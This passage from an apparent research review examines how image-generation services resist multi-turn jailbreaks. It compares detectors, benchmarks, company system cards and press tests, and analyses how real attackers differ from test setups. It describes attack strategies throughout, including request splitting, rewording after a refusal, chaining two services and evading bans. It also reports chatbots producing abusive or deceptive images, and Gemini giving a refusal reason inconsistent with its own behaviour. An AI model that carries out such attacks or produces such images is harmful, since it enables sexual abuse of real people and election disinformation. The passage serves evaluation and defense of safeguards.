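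When the memory check blocks a request, Inception treats the block like any other refusal and divides the request further. This may be one reason its success rate fell by only 5 to 7 percentage points, while Think-Twice prompting stopped nearly all of the fixed scripts. The attacks, services and judges also differed, so the two results don't show how much of the gap comes from adaptation.

Replacing the picture filter with captions made the service less safe, presumably because a caption can omit the detail that makes a picture harmful. LlavaGuard, a safety model that handles pictures and text, was a better picture filter. When it was the only filter, Inception succeeded on 22.7% of the UnsafeDiff requests, close to the 21.3% for OpenAI's two filters and the memory check combined. For this attack, a service might gain as much from improving its output filter as from reading the conversation.

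Another defense flagged text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. A request cut into fragments reads oddly when joined, so its perplexity tends to be high. But people who refine a picture over several messages also write fragments. Zhao and colleagues split harmless prompts in the same way as harmful ones, and the check flagged so many of the harmless prompts that the researchers judged it unreliable. Real users might write more natural messages than the splitting program did, so the test may overstate the problem. The perplexity check was the only one of these defenses for which the researchers measured false alarms.

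### Whether editing services take the picture into account

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial services consider an uploaded picture as well as the instruction. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, has 660 pictures, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones in each of 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers chose the safe pictures with the lowest risk scores from OpenAI's moderation tool and the unsafe ones with the highest.

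They combined every picture with the same nine instructions, which gave 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the brightness. Three reduced risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked for something harmful. Because the wording never changed, any difference in how a service treated safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

The four systems were a small version of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and both the online API and downloadable versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor. The table gives the share of requests blocked, counting persistent errors as blocks. It leaves out the downloadable Qwen model, which blocked nothing.

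| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Whether Gemini and GPT refused depended far more on the instruction than on the picture. They refused harmful instructions more than 80% of the time, even with a safe picture, but refused neutral instructions with an unsafe picture less than a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that these systems rely mainly on text.

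However, "vision-blind" is too strong a term. When the instruction was neutral, an unsafe picture more than doubled Gemini's refusal rate and more than tripled GPT's. The picture made no difference when the instruction was harmful, but there is good reason to refuse those requests whatever the picture shows.

Qwen's API, by contrast, blocked about 2% of requests with safe pictures and 12% of those with unsafe ones, almost regardless of the instruction. These figures point to a filter on the picture, though Yang and colleagues suggest that the API uses a basic text filter. Nearly half of the blocked requests with unsafe pictures involved sexual content.

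Sexual pictures were also the main exception for the other two services. GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9% and 68.1%, so it was no stricter with unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the maturity of nudity detectors. Hateful meaning depends more on context, which makes it harder to detect in a picture.

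A low refusal rate for neutral edits isn't necessarily a failure, because an edit like brightening a violent photo adds no new harm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response is debatable. Their benchmark also records only whether the service allowed the request, not whether the edited picture was harmful.

EditSafetyBench tests single edits, and it lacks the case that matters most in a multi-turn jailbreak, where the old picture has usually passed the service's checks and the new instruction looks harmless, but the result is harmful. In the benchmark, a safe picture with a neutral instruction leads to a safe result. It can therefore show whether a service responds to both the picture and the text, but not whether the service can predict what they will produce together. Lee and colleagues' single-edit test in UniSAFE comes closer to testing this.

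### What happens to detectors in longer text conversations

Two 2026 studies measured how well detectors perform on whole conversations. Both tested text chatbots, not image generators, so their numbers don't measure how often an image service would fail.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) adapts a detector called GradSafe. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which is how the chatbot's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores new text by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

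The researchers applied the detector to stretches of one or more user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring stretch. They tested it on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations treated as harmless, which were chosen to have a similar mix of lengths. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

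On the chatbot Llama 3.1 8B, the detector did worse when it read more of the conversation. Its AUC was 0.81 when it read one message at a time, 0.76 with three messages and 0.74 with the full history. It still worked on conversations of seven or more user messages, but its AUC was higher for single messages (0.86) than for the full history (0.74). Sheta and Masoudi suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one.

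Dilution doesn't always happen, though. On another chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was barely better than guessing, and it did best with the full history, at an AUC of 0.59. The type of attack mattered too. Against 149 successful Crescendo conversations on Llama, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for three, which means that with three messages the detector tended to rate the attacks as more innocent than ordinary chats. The detector read only the user's messages, and in a Crescendo attack the chatbot writes most of the harmful text.

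Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, propose a guardrail that updates a safety score after every turn and ends the conversation if the score falls too low. The score can combine an existing jailbreak classifier with a measure of how unusual the latest turn is. They set the threshold using known attacks, so that the guardrail stops a chosen share of them in time. Its guarantee is

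P(τ ≤ τ\*) ≥ γ

where τ is the last turn whose reply the user sees, τ\* is the last turn before the chatbot's first harmful reply, and γ is the chosen share. If γ is 90% and the developer has 60 known attacks, the threshold must stop at least 55 of them in time. That is slightly more than 90%, to allow for the small sample.

The guarantee assumes that new attacks come from the same mix as the known ones, which is unlikely once attackers invent new methods. When the researchers tested strategies missing from the calibration set, the guarantee held in most but not all cases. It also doesn't limit how often the guardrail ends harmless conversations, so a guardrail that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

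The study therefore reports false refusals separately, counting each harmless conversation that the guardrail ends. Among existing detectors, it tests a small version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, with and without the conversation history. The researchers set both versions to end 5% of harmless conversations. On attacks generated by Gemini models, 22.6% succeeded when the classifier saw only the current turn and 60.6% when it also saw the history. On attacks generated by GPT models, the figures were 22.1% and 42.8%. On attacks written by people, history lowered the rate from 40.7% to 37.2%, a difference of only three conversations.

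A detector trained on single messages may handle long transcripts poorly. This could explain why the general-purpose model that Leng and colleagues used as a monitor did much better with hateful picture stories.

### How wrongful refusals add up

A wrongful refusal blocks a request that the service's rules allow. As with repeated tries, the chance of at least one grows with each message. If a guardrail wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 20 messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. To keep that chance at 1%, the guardrail could wrongly refuse only about one message in 2,000.

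Refusals are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose 5% of users, such as medical illustrators and horror artists, have 20% of their messages refused and everyone else has none. The average is still 1% per message, and only about 5% of 20-message conversations contain a refusal, but the affected users have an average of four messages refused per conversation. A guardrail that rereads the history could make this worse, because the same misclassified sentence might trigger a refusal at every later turn.

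EditSafetyBench shows that how often services block harmless requests depends heavily on the picture's subject. Across safe edits and requests to make unsafe pictures less harmful, Gemini blocked 14.0% and GPT 11.5%. For neutral and risk-reducing edits to safe pictures, the rates were 10.9% and 7.0%. They fell to 3.6% and 0.7% on 200 everyday photos unrelated to the risk categories. Even a 3.6% rate would give a 31% chance of at least one refusal in ten edits, if refusals were independent. Both services also blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or tone down an unsafe picture, which users might make to share it responsibly.

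Whether a refusal is wrong depends on the company's policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label one set of pictures under five policies. The share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. A tester who applies the wrong company's policy could count correct refusals as false alarms or miss real false alarms.

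False alarms also matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a guardrail stops 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would stop 950 attacks and 49,950 harmless conversations, so about 98% of its stops would be false alarms.

### What a fair test of a defense needs

The harmless conversations in a test should be as long as the attacks and involve the same kinds of edits. Otherwise a guardrail could score well by treating every long conversation as suspicious. Some should request images close to forbidden subjects, such as a battle painting or an anatomical drawing, and others should be ordinary. Testers should report results for the two groups separately.

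Real conversations give a better measure of false alarms than invented ones. Sheta and Masoudi chose a threshold for their three-message detector using harmless chats written by a language model. At that threshold, the detector flagged 8.7% of the invented chats and 90.9% of the real ones. A few of the real chats contained jailbreak text, so not all of the alarms were false, but the detector would still have been unusable.

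A test also needs an attacker who can adapt to the new guardrail. The attacker should have the same message limit with and without it, since the guardrail may only make successful attacks take more messages. If the attacking program was built for the old guardrails, the testers should let it learn from the new one's refusals before measuring its success.

Guardrails can be compared fairly only at the same false alarm rate, and the tester must say whether that rate is per message or per conversation. Suppose one guardrail stops 90% of attacks and 12% of harmless conversations, while another stops 75% and 2%, so neither is clearly better. If the first stops only 60% of attacks once its threshold is loosened so that it also stops only 2% of harmless conversations, the second is better at that rate. Showing that a false alarm rate is low takes many harmless conversations. Even if a guardrail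 refuses none of them, a tester needs about 300 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

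## Tests of products in public use

Users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok get whatever chat model, filters and session memory the company is running that day. Companies test these products with thousands of prompts and publish some of the results. Journalists, campaign groups and security firms also test them, usually with a few hand-typed requests. OpenAI's safety documents for Images 2.0 and 2.5, and Google's for two of its 2026 image models, contain no results for harmful multi-turn conversations. The outside tests include a few such conversations, mostly as single examples.

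### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 describes an automated test with 3,112 prompts written to produce images that break the company's rules. A grading model judged the generated images, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgments. The company then measured how many of the violating images its prompt check and its image check would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
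|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images before any blocking | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The two checks caught a smaller share of these images than in instant mode, perhaps because thinking mode had already turned the most blatant requests into safe pictures and left the subtler ones. The share of violating images that would have reached users was almost the same in both modes.

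The separate figures for the two checks give a rough estimate of how much more often a multi-turn jailbreak might produce a violating image. If every message looked harmless and the prompt check caught nothing, the image check alone would have missed 87 of the 685 violating images in instant mode, and users would have received a violating image in 2.8% of attempts instead of 0.9%. This estimate assumes that conversations lead to the same mix of images as single prompts, which OpenAI did not test.

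The September card for Images 2.5 reports results differently. OpenAI recorded whether the service responded to each prompt by showing a safe image, blocking the request or showing an unsafe image. It showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. The April figure for Images 2.0 was about 0.9%, so the test or the product had changed, and the headline figures in the two cards are not comparable. The September card also omits the separate catch rates for prompts and images.

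Its results by category show that the service relies on blocking most for sexual images. The better-scoring version blocked 89.1% of those prompts, and only 10.4% led to a safe picture. For hate, 87.7% led to a safe picture. A conversation that got past the checks would therefore probably do more damage with sexual content. The same version produced no unsafe images for extremism, but the published percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as about 9%.

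Neither card reports testing by human attackers, though a bioweapons expert reviewed some of the pictures from Images 2.0. The cards also don't give a rate of wrongful refusals, which OpenAI examined in its 2025 addendum on the GPT-4o image generator. The lack of a multi-turn result is striking because OpenAI promoted Images 2.5 as better at following instructions "across multiple turns", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026).

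### Google's model cards and xAI's warning

Google tests its image models in multi-turn conversations, but the results it describes concern quality rather than safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February model card for Nano Banana 2, reports that people compared the output of several models side by side, including in multi-turn editing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), published in June, covers both "static and dynamic conversations", which presumably means scripted ones and ones that respond to the model's output. A similar procedure could measure safety if the testers used both harmful requests and matching harmless ones.

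On safety, both cards list automated tests, reviews by evaluators outside the development team, and red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model break the rules. Neither gives the number of testers, a success rate or a rate of wrongful refusals. Google DeepMind also lists safety filtering among the protections but doesn't report how much each protection catches. The cards refer readers to the underlying language models' cards for more safety details. Outside researchers have published some figures. For example, Kharlapenko and colleagues found a 9.5% success rate for nudity on Nano Banana 2 with single prompts.

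xAI's terms of service warn that Grok may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or write suggestively, as Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports. The company has also announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026). A warning and a stated rule tell users what xAI permits or tries to prevent, but they don't show how often the guardrails work.

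### Election images before the US midterms

The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and repeated the tests in October. All six produced fake election material in the spring, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a false government memo about ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive.

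In October, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, although EconoTimes notes that an invisible one remained. The other three generators changed little.

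Using the same prompts on both dates makes the comparison more informative than two unrelated tests. But Ahmed describes individual pictures without giving success rates, so small changes are hard to interpret. If ChatGPT had a one-in-five chance of producing a realistic fake on each attempt, ten attempts would produce none about 11% of the time. The consistent switch to cartoons is better evidence of a deliberate change because it is a new response as well as an absence of realistic fakes.

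The spring test also included a clear multi-turn failure. When the testers asked ChatGPT for a fake Homeland Security memo, the slower version offered to label it as fictional and then refused to remove the label, but the faster version removed it on request. In October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused outright. A tester who recorded only "ChatGPT" in the spring, without the version, could have reported either that the guardrail held or that it failed.

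In another case, Runway, an image and video service, drew a requested scene but left out the detail that would have made it look like ballot fraud. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, made by another company, and it added the missing detail. Gemini received only a picture and one instruction, so this wasn't a multi-turn jailbreak of either service. But it shows that counting Runway's altered picture as a complete success would overstate the protection. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, though a refusal by Runway would not stop a user from uploading a similar picture from elsewhere.

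OpenAI did much worse in a later test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's examples mostly concerned voting and fraud, so ChatGPT could have improved on those subjects while remaining weak on claims about candidates.

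OpenAI's own rate for unsafe political images in September was at most 0.71%. Chance cannot explain the gap between that and 80%, so the prompts, the judges or the definitions of a violation must differ greatly. A more permissive policy may explain only part of the gap. A company may allow a picture of a politician that an outside group considers disinformation, but OpenAI's card also lists fabricated depictions of real people as violations.

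### A weakness that survived a patch

*ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, by the British security company Mindgard, examines a prompt that was circulating online in early May 2026. With small changes, the prompt led ChatGPT to produce graphic images of sexual abuse and torture that it had not asked for. As described, this is a single-turn jailbreak, so it doesn't show whether session memory weakens ChatGPT's guardrails. The report also records what happened when a company tried to fix a weakness.

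Malwarebytes, another security company, reports that Mindgard informed OpenAI in May but apparently received no answer. When the BBC asked about the findings in June, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" (quoted in The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts*, 2026).

TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that by 19 June the researchers were saying that small changes to the prompt still worked. Mindgard believes OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such images. That would fit the result, but so would a broader safeguard that missed the new wording, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart.

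Press reports differ on which version the company tested. The News International describes GPT-5.4 as the latest version of ChatGPT, while InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) calls it the second most recent. Even the correct version name would identify only the chat model, not the image model or the filters.

Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok on 11 June and reported this to xAI the next day. It received an automated reply and published its findings on 14 July. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard had supplied a video of the jailbreak working the previous weekend and said repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

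The two reports are compatible. If a prompt works in one of ten attempts, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵). xAI could also have changed a filter between the two tests, or the testers' accounts could have had different settings. A video can prove that a service produced a harmful image once, but estimating how often it does so requires a count of every attempt, including failures. Mindgard reports no such count, and it sells security testing, so it has an interest in striking examples.

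### Refusals that depend on the wording

In October 2026, the Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. Young (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* that ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but made the edit after a reworded request. Claude, which has no image-editing feature, replied that it would not make such an edit anyway.

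The newspaper ran similar tests with a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. ChatGPT removed both. Gemini removed the habit but refused to remove the turban until the testers reworded the request. The reversal therefore happened with two different pictures. This makes a random lapse less likely, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

It is unclear whether these reversals were multi-turn jailbreaks, because the reworded request might also have worked in a new chat. It is also unclear whether the edit broke any company's rules. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, told the Guardian that removing a hijab may not clearly violate platform rules but is still harmful. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress, so their limit was apparently nudity. Gemini was inconsistent whatever the rules were, because it refused an edit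 and then performed it.

Gemini's explanation for its refusal did not match its behavior. Bot Mutiny notes that the refusal referred to photos of real people, although the woman was AI-generated, and that Gemini removed the nun's habit despite the reason it had given. A chatbot can give a plausible explanation without access to the filter that blocked the request. Grok's statement to the Brennan Center's testers that its rules did not list election disinformation may be unreliable for the same reason. Testers should check such statements against the company's published policy.

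### What testing the live product adds and costs

A test in the consumer app covers the company's session memory and current filters. It can also reveal differences that a test of the image model alone would miss, as with the two ChatGPT modes and the fictional label.

Companies have disputed test results by citing the difference between apps and developer interfaces. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, tested chatbots' text answers through developer interfaces in August 2026. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the models were out of date and reported that its own retest on the Gemini website gave correct answers. Full Fact had chosen developer interfaces partly because testers cannot tell which version people are using in an app. A developer interface lets testers identify the version, but that version may differ from the public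 product.

Testing by hand also limits the number of attempts. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported election disinformation in 41% of 160 runs, with 40 prompts tried on each of four generators. With only 40 runs, a rate near 41% for one generator has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six image and video generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest. The results varied widely between services. A test of that size can reveal large differences in policy, but detecting a small change in one service would require many repeats.

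*Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025) reports 24 attempts across eight cases, some single-turn and some multi-turn. Gemini returned 21 images, and two human reviewers classified 19 as unsafe, which is 90% of the images and 79% of the attempts. Twelve of the unsafe images were only suggestive, so if only explicit images counted as unsafe, the rate would be 29% of attempts. The totals combine single-turn and multi-turn attempts, so they don't show whether conversation made Gemini less safe.

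### How long a result lasts

A result from a live product describes the service only as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November, so a six-month study of Images 2.0 would have ended after the company had replaced it at least once. The filters can also change between releases, as they did after the Mindgard report.

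Changes can also make a service stricter with permitted requests. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie industry complained that the model, which they had relied on for product pictures for months, had suddenly begun to reject them. One complaint doesn't establish that Google changed the filter or that the refusals were wrong under its policy. But a test for wrongful refusals run before the rejections began would have missed any such problem.

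An old failure rate may therefore be too high or too low for the current product. The Brennan Center's spring result no longer applied to ChatGPT in October, and Meta AI's refusal in April was false reassurance about its behavior six months later. The pictures are still valid evidence that the failures happened.

Retesting only the original prompt after a patch can be misleading, because the company may have blocked that wording and little else. Testers can get a better picture by setting aside several reworded versions, along with harmless requests on similar subjects, before they report the weakness. Suppose the original prompt succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts before a patch and in none of 20 afterward, while the reworded versions succeed in 11 of 20 both times. The patch has blocked the reported prompt but not the broader weakness. If the service has also begun to refuse half of the harmless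 requests, the patch has made it worse for ordinary users.

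## How real attackers differ from the attackers in the tests

A person who wants a forbidden picture can reword a refused message, open a second account, upload a photo of someone they know or finish the picture in another program. Most tests leave out at least some of these options. They also leave out some obstacles that real attackers face, so their results can understate or overstate the risk.

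| Assumption | Tests that make it | How the guardrail looks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages fixed in advance | CoJ-Bench, UniSAFE | Usually stronger than it is |
| A set number of turns | UniSAFE | Usually stronger |
| One session and one account | CoJ-Bench, UniSAFE | Stronger, if the service keeps track of refusals |
| No photo of a real person | CoJ-Bench, VisionFlow | Stronger against abuse of private individuals |
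| No second tool | Nearly all | Stronger |
| Expert effort | Inception, DREAM | Weaker than it is for most users |
| No penalty for trying | VisionFlow | Weaker |

### What people do when they attack image models

The most direct evidence comes from the social network X, where users can publicly ask Grok for pictures. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and analyzed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An open vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these as requests for sexualized pictures of real people that Grok had fulfilled. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person shown, so that person may have consented.

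Most of the requests were for changes to an existing picture. About 60% asked for more revealing clothing, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Fontana and colleagues call this incremental editing. They counted kinds of change rather than turns, and one message can ask for several changes, so the log doesn't show how many of the pictures came from multi-turn jailbreaks. It probably misses some, because the reviewer confirmed only explicit requests, and an attacker using a good multi-turn jailbreak may never state the goal. Many users apparently got the pictures they wanted through explicit requests.

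The log can't provide a success rate either, because it includes only conversations in which Grok made an image. The rate would be 76% if users made 2,000 such requests in the sampled conversations, and about 8% if they made 20,000.

A public contest, *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), shows more of the failed attempts. It invited people to find prompts that look harmless but produce harmful pictures. Between July and October 2023, participants typed prompts and saw up to 12 pictures for each, made by DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They could then revise the prompt and try again. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a result.

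The median participant tried seven prompts, but one tried about 7,161, more than everyone else combined. Leaving out that person lowers the average from 57 prompts to about 24. Misuse on X was also concentrated, with 170 of the 839 users responsible for 56% of the confirmed cases. Many people soon give up and a few continue for weeks, so a test that gives every simulated attacker ten messages doesn't represent either group.

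Any harmful picture counted in the contest, whereas a real attacker usually wants a particular one. Participants also revised standalone prompts, so the results don't cover what happens when a system remembers earlier prompts in a session. They reported using no specific attack strategy for half of the submissions, which fits the contest's focus on prompts that produce harmful pictures for no obvious reason.

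Participants did not always judge their own success reliably. They reported stereotypes or bias in 407 submissions, but at least three of the five professional raters agreed with them in only three cases. Some of that gap may reflect cultural knowledge that the raters lacked. In any test with human attackers, someone other than the attacker should judge the pictures.

### Fixed messages and a set number of turns

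On text models, attacks adapted to a defense can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of them had success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in outside text. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search program that adapted to the responses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A contest with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

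Those experiments assume an attacker with a large computing budget, which few users of an image service have. But even ready-made attacks can expose weaknesses in a filter that tests with plain prompts miss. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a keyword filter. Plain prompts produced harmful pictures 2% of the time, while prompts from the older attack MMA-Diffusion did so 64% of the time.

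Fixed messages can also make a system look weaker than it is, if the testers keep only the messages that worked. *MultiBreak*, a text benchmark of 10,389 machine-written conversations, tried candidates on several chatbots and kept those that succeeded often. Its success rates therefore measure how well proven attacks work, and most users would not have those attacks.

*MultiBreak* conversations have two to six user messages, and those in UniSAFE's editing test have four. Conversations by human attackers vary more in length. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents MHJ, a dataset of 537 conversations in which experienced testers successfully attacked text chatbots. They average 5.4 user messages, and *MultiBreak* reports that the longest has 34.

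A test that allows only a few messages can miss a weakness. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) built an attack program that works in phases and chooses each step based on the chatbot's responses. It succeeded about 29% to 36% of the time when they stopped it after one of the early phases, and 97.6% of the time with the later phases. The later phases use different techniques as well as more messages, so the increase isn't due to length alone.

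Real attackers also stop once they have what they want, whereas a fixed-length test continues. UniSAFE's judges rate only the last picture, even though an attacker may have succeeded with an earlier one.

### Photos of real people

CoJ-Bench and VisionFlow start from text, and UniSAFE starts from pictures generated by Gemini, but the requests on X mostly involved photos of real people. The same instruction to put someone in a swimsuit may be allowed for an invented character but abusive for a stranger's photo. A test that uses only invented people can't show whether a guardrail would stop that abuse, so it makes guardrails look stronger than they are.

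Sometimes the harm also depends on a second picture. In about 28% of the confirmed conversations on X, the user asked for a particular costume, typically by supplying a picture of it along with a picture of the target. A filter would have to consider the instruction and both pictures to recognize what the result would show.

A safeguard that recognizes only celebrities would miss private individuals, who made up about 23% of the targets in Fontana and colleagues' classification. That figure is uncertain, because the model they used to identify people's public roles was right only 52% of the time in a check. For public figures, a test with invented faces can make a service look weaker than it is, because an invented face won't trigger any special safeguard the service has for famous people.

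### A second tool

An attacker can divide the work between services so that neither has to be jailbroken. Jones and colleagues describe this with a set of available models, M. At step n, the attacker looks at all the earlier prompts and outputs, then chooses a model mₙ from the set and a prompt xₙ. The output is

oₙ = mₙ(xₙ)

and the attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1, where r is a yes-or-no test for the harmful result. The usual test of one service is the case where M contains a single model.

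For an experiment with DALL·E 3 and an open editing model, researchers wrote 300 descriptions of people doing various things. The goal was to get a picture of each scene with the people nude. A picture counted as a success only if it was high quality, showed the right activity and included nudity. The researchers labeled all the pictures themselves, in shuffled order, without knowing which method had made them.

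| Scenes (100 each) | Best result with one model | Both models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 4% | 14% |
| Unrealistic settings | 2% | 30% |
| Yoga on a beach | 12% | 54% |

DALL·E 3 refused the explicit requests, while the open model attempted them but often drew them badly. By using both, the attacker could get explicit pictures that were better drawn than the open model's own. A stricter output filter on DALL·E 3 would not have prevented this, because the pictures DALL·E 3 returned were harmless. The experiment measures how much one company's guardrail protects the public, which can be very little even when the guardrail works as intended.

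The same thing happened with commercial products in the Brennan Center's election test, where Gemini added the detail that Runway had left out. Open models have also improved since 2024. In UniSAFE, Qwen-Image produced the harmful target from a direct request 73% of the time. Some attackers may therefore no longer need a well-guarded service for any part of the work.

### Accounts and penalties

In most tests, an attacker loses only one message when the model refuses. Li, Han and colleagues set a time limit for their testers but didn't penalize them for sending many messages, and they suggest that future defenses could limit the rate of messages. Shen and colleagues list other obstacles in real services, including caps on session length, monitors that flag long conversations, and cost. Tests that leave out these obstacles make a service look weaker than it is.

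Bans could matter a great deal for attacks that need many attempts. If each message had a 5% chance of getting the account suspended, an attacker who needed 12 messages, about the average for Inception's successes on the VBCDE requests, would finish before a suspension only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If the attacker could start over on a second account, the chance of finishing at least once would rise to 79%. A realistic test therefore has to include both bans and the ways attackers get around them.

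Penalties on X do not seem to have stopped the most persistent users quickly. Nine accounts were responsible for 20% of the confirmed cases, or roughly 34 each in 37 days, in only the sample of Grok's conversations that the researchers saw. The researchers didn't check whether X suspended any of these users. They also counted accounts, so one person with three accounts would appear as three users.

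The price of an account affects how much a ban deters people. In January 2026, before the study began, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so a banned user would probably have had to pay again. A user who has only been refused can start a new chat without another payment, and this may be enough to remove earlier refusals from the model's context. A test that ends at the first refusal doesn't cover even this simple workaround.

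### How much skill an attacker needs

The MHJ testers were far from typical users, as most had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. Li, Han and colleagues gave them up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests, and if an attempt was only partly successful or a reviewer rejected it, another person could start again. One of the four defenses, CYGNET, had stopped every automated attack in its developers' tests, but the testers got past it on 70.4% of the requests. Against the other three, their success rate was about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

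Besides their skill, the human attackers could use several turns of conversation, while the automated attacks had only one. 92% of the human attackers' successes took more than one turn. They could also adjust how random the chatbot's answers were. However, some of the automated attacks used the model's internal workings, which the human attackers couldn't see. The study shows that the defenses were weak against experienced people in conversation, but it doesn't separate the effect of using people from the effect of allowing several turns.

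Few programs could hold such a conversation at the time, and the researchers left out Crescendo because its code was not yet available. Newer programs such as AMT-X can. On six recent chatbots, AMT-X succeeded 97.6% to 100% of the time if an answer needed only one essential harmful element, and 66.7% to 78.6% if it had to be complete enough to act on. These rates are not directly comparable with the human results, because the program pursued only seven goals, attacked chatbots without added filters, and received feedback from a judge, which a real attacker would normally lack. Still, testers no longer need a team of experts to produce strong multi-turn attacks on text models.

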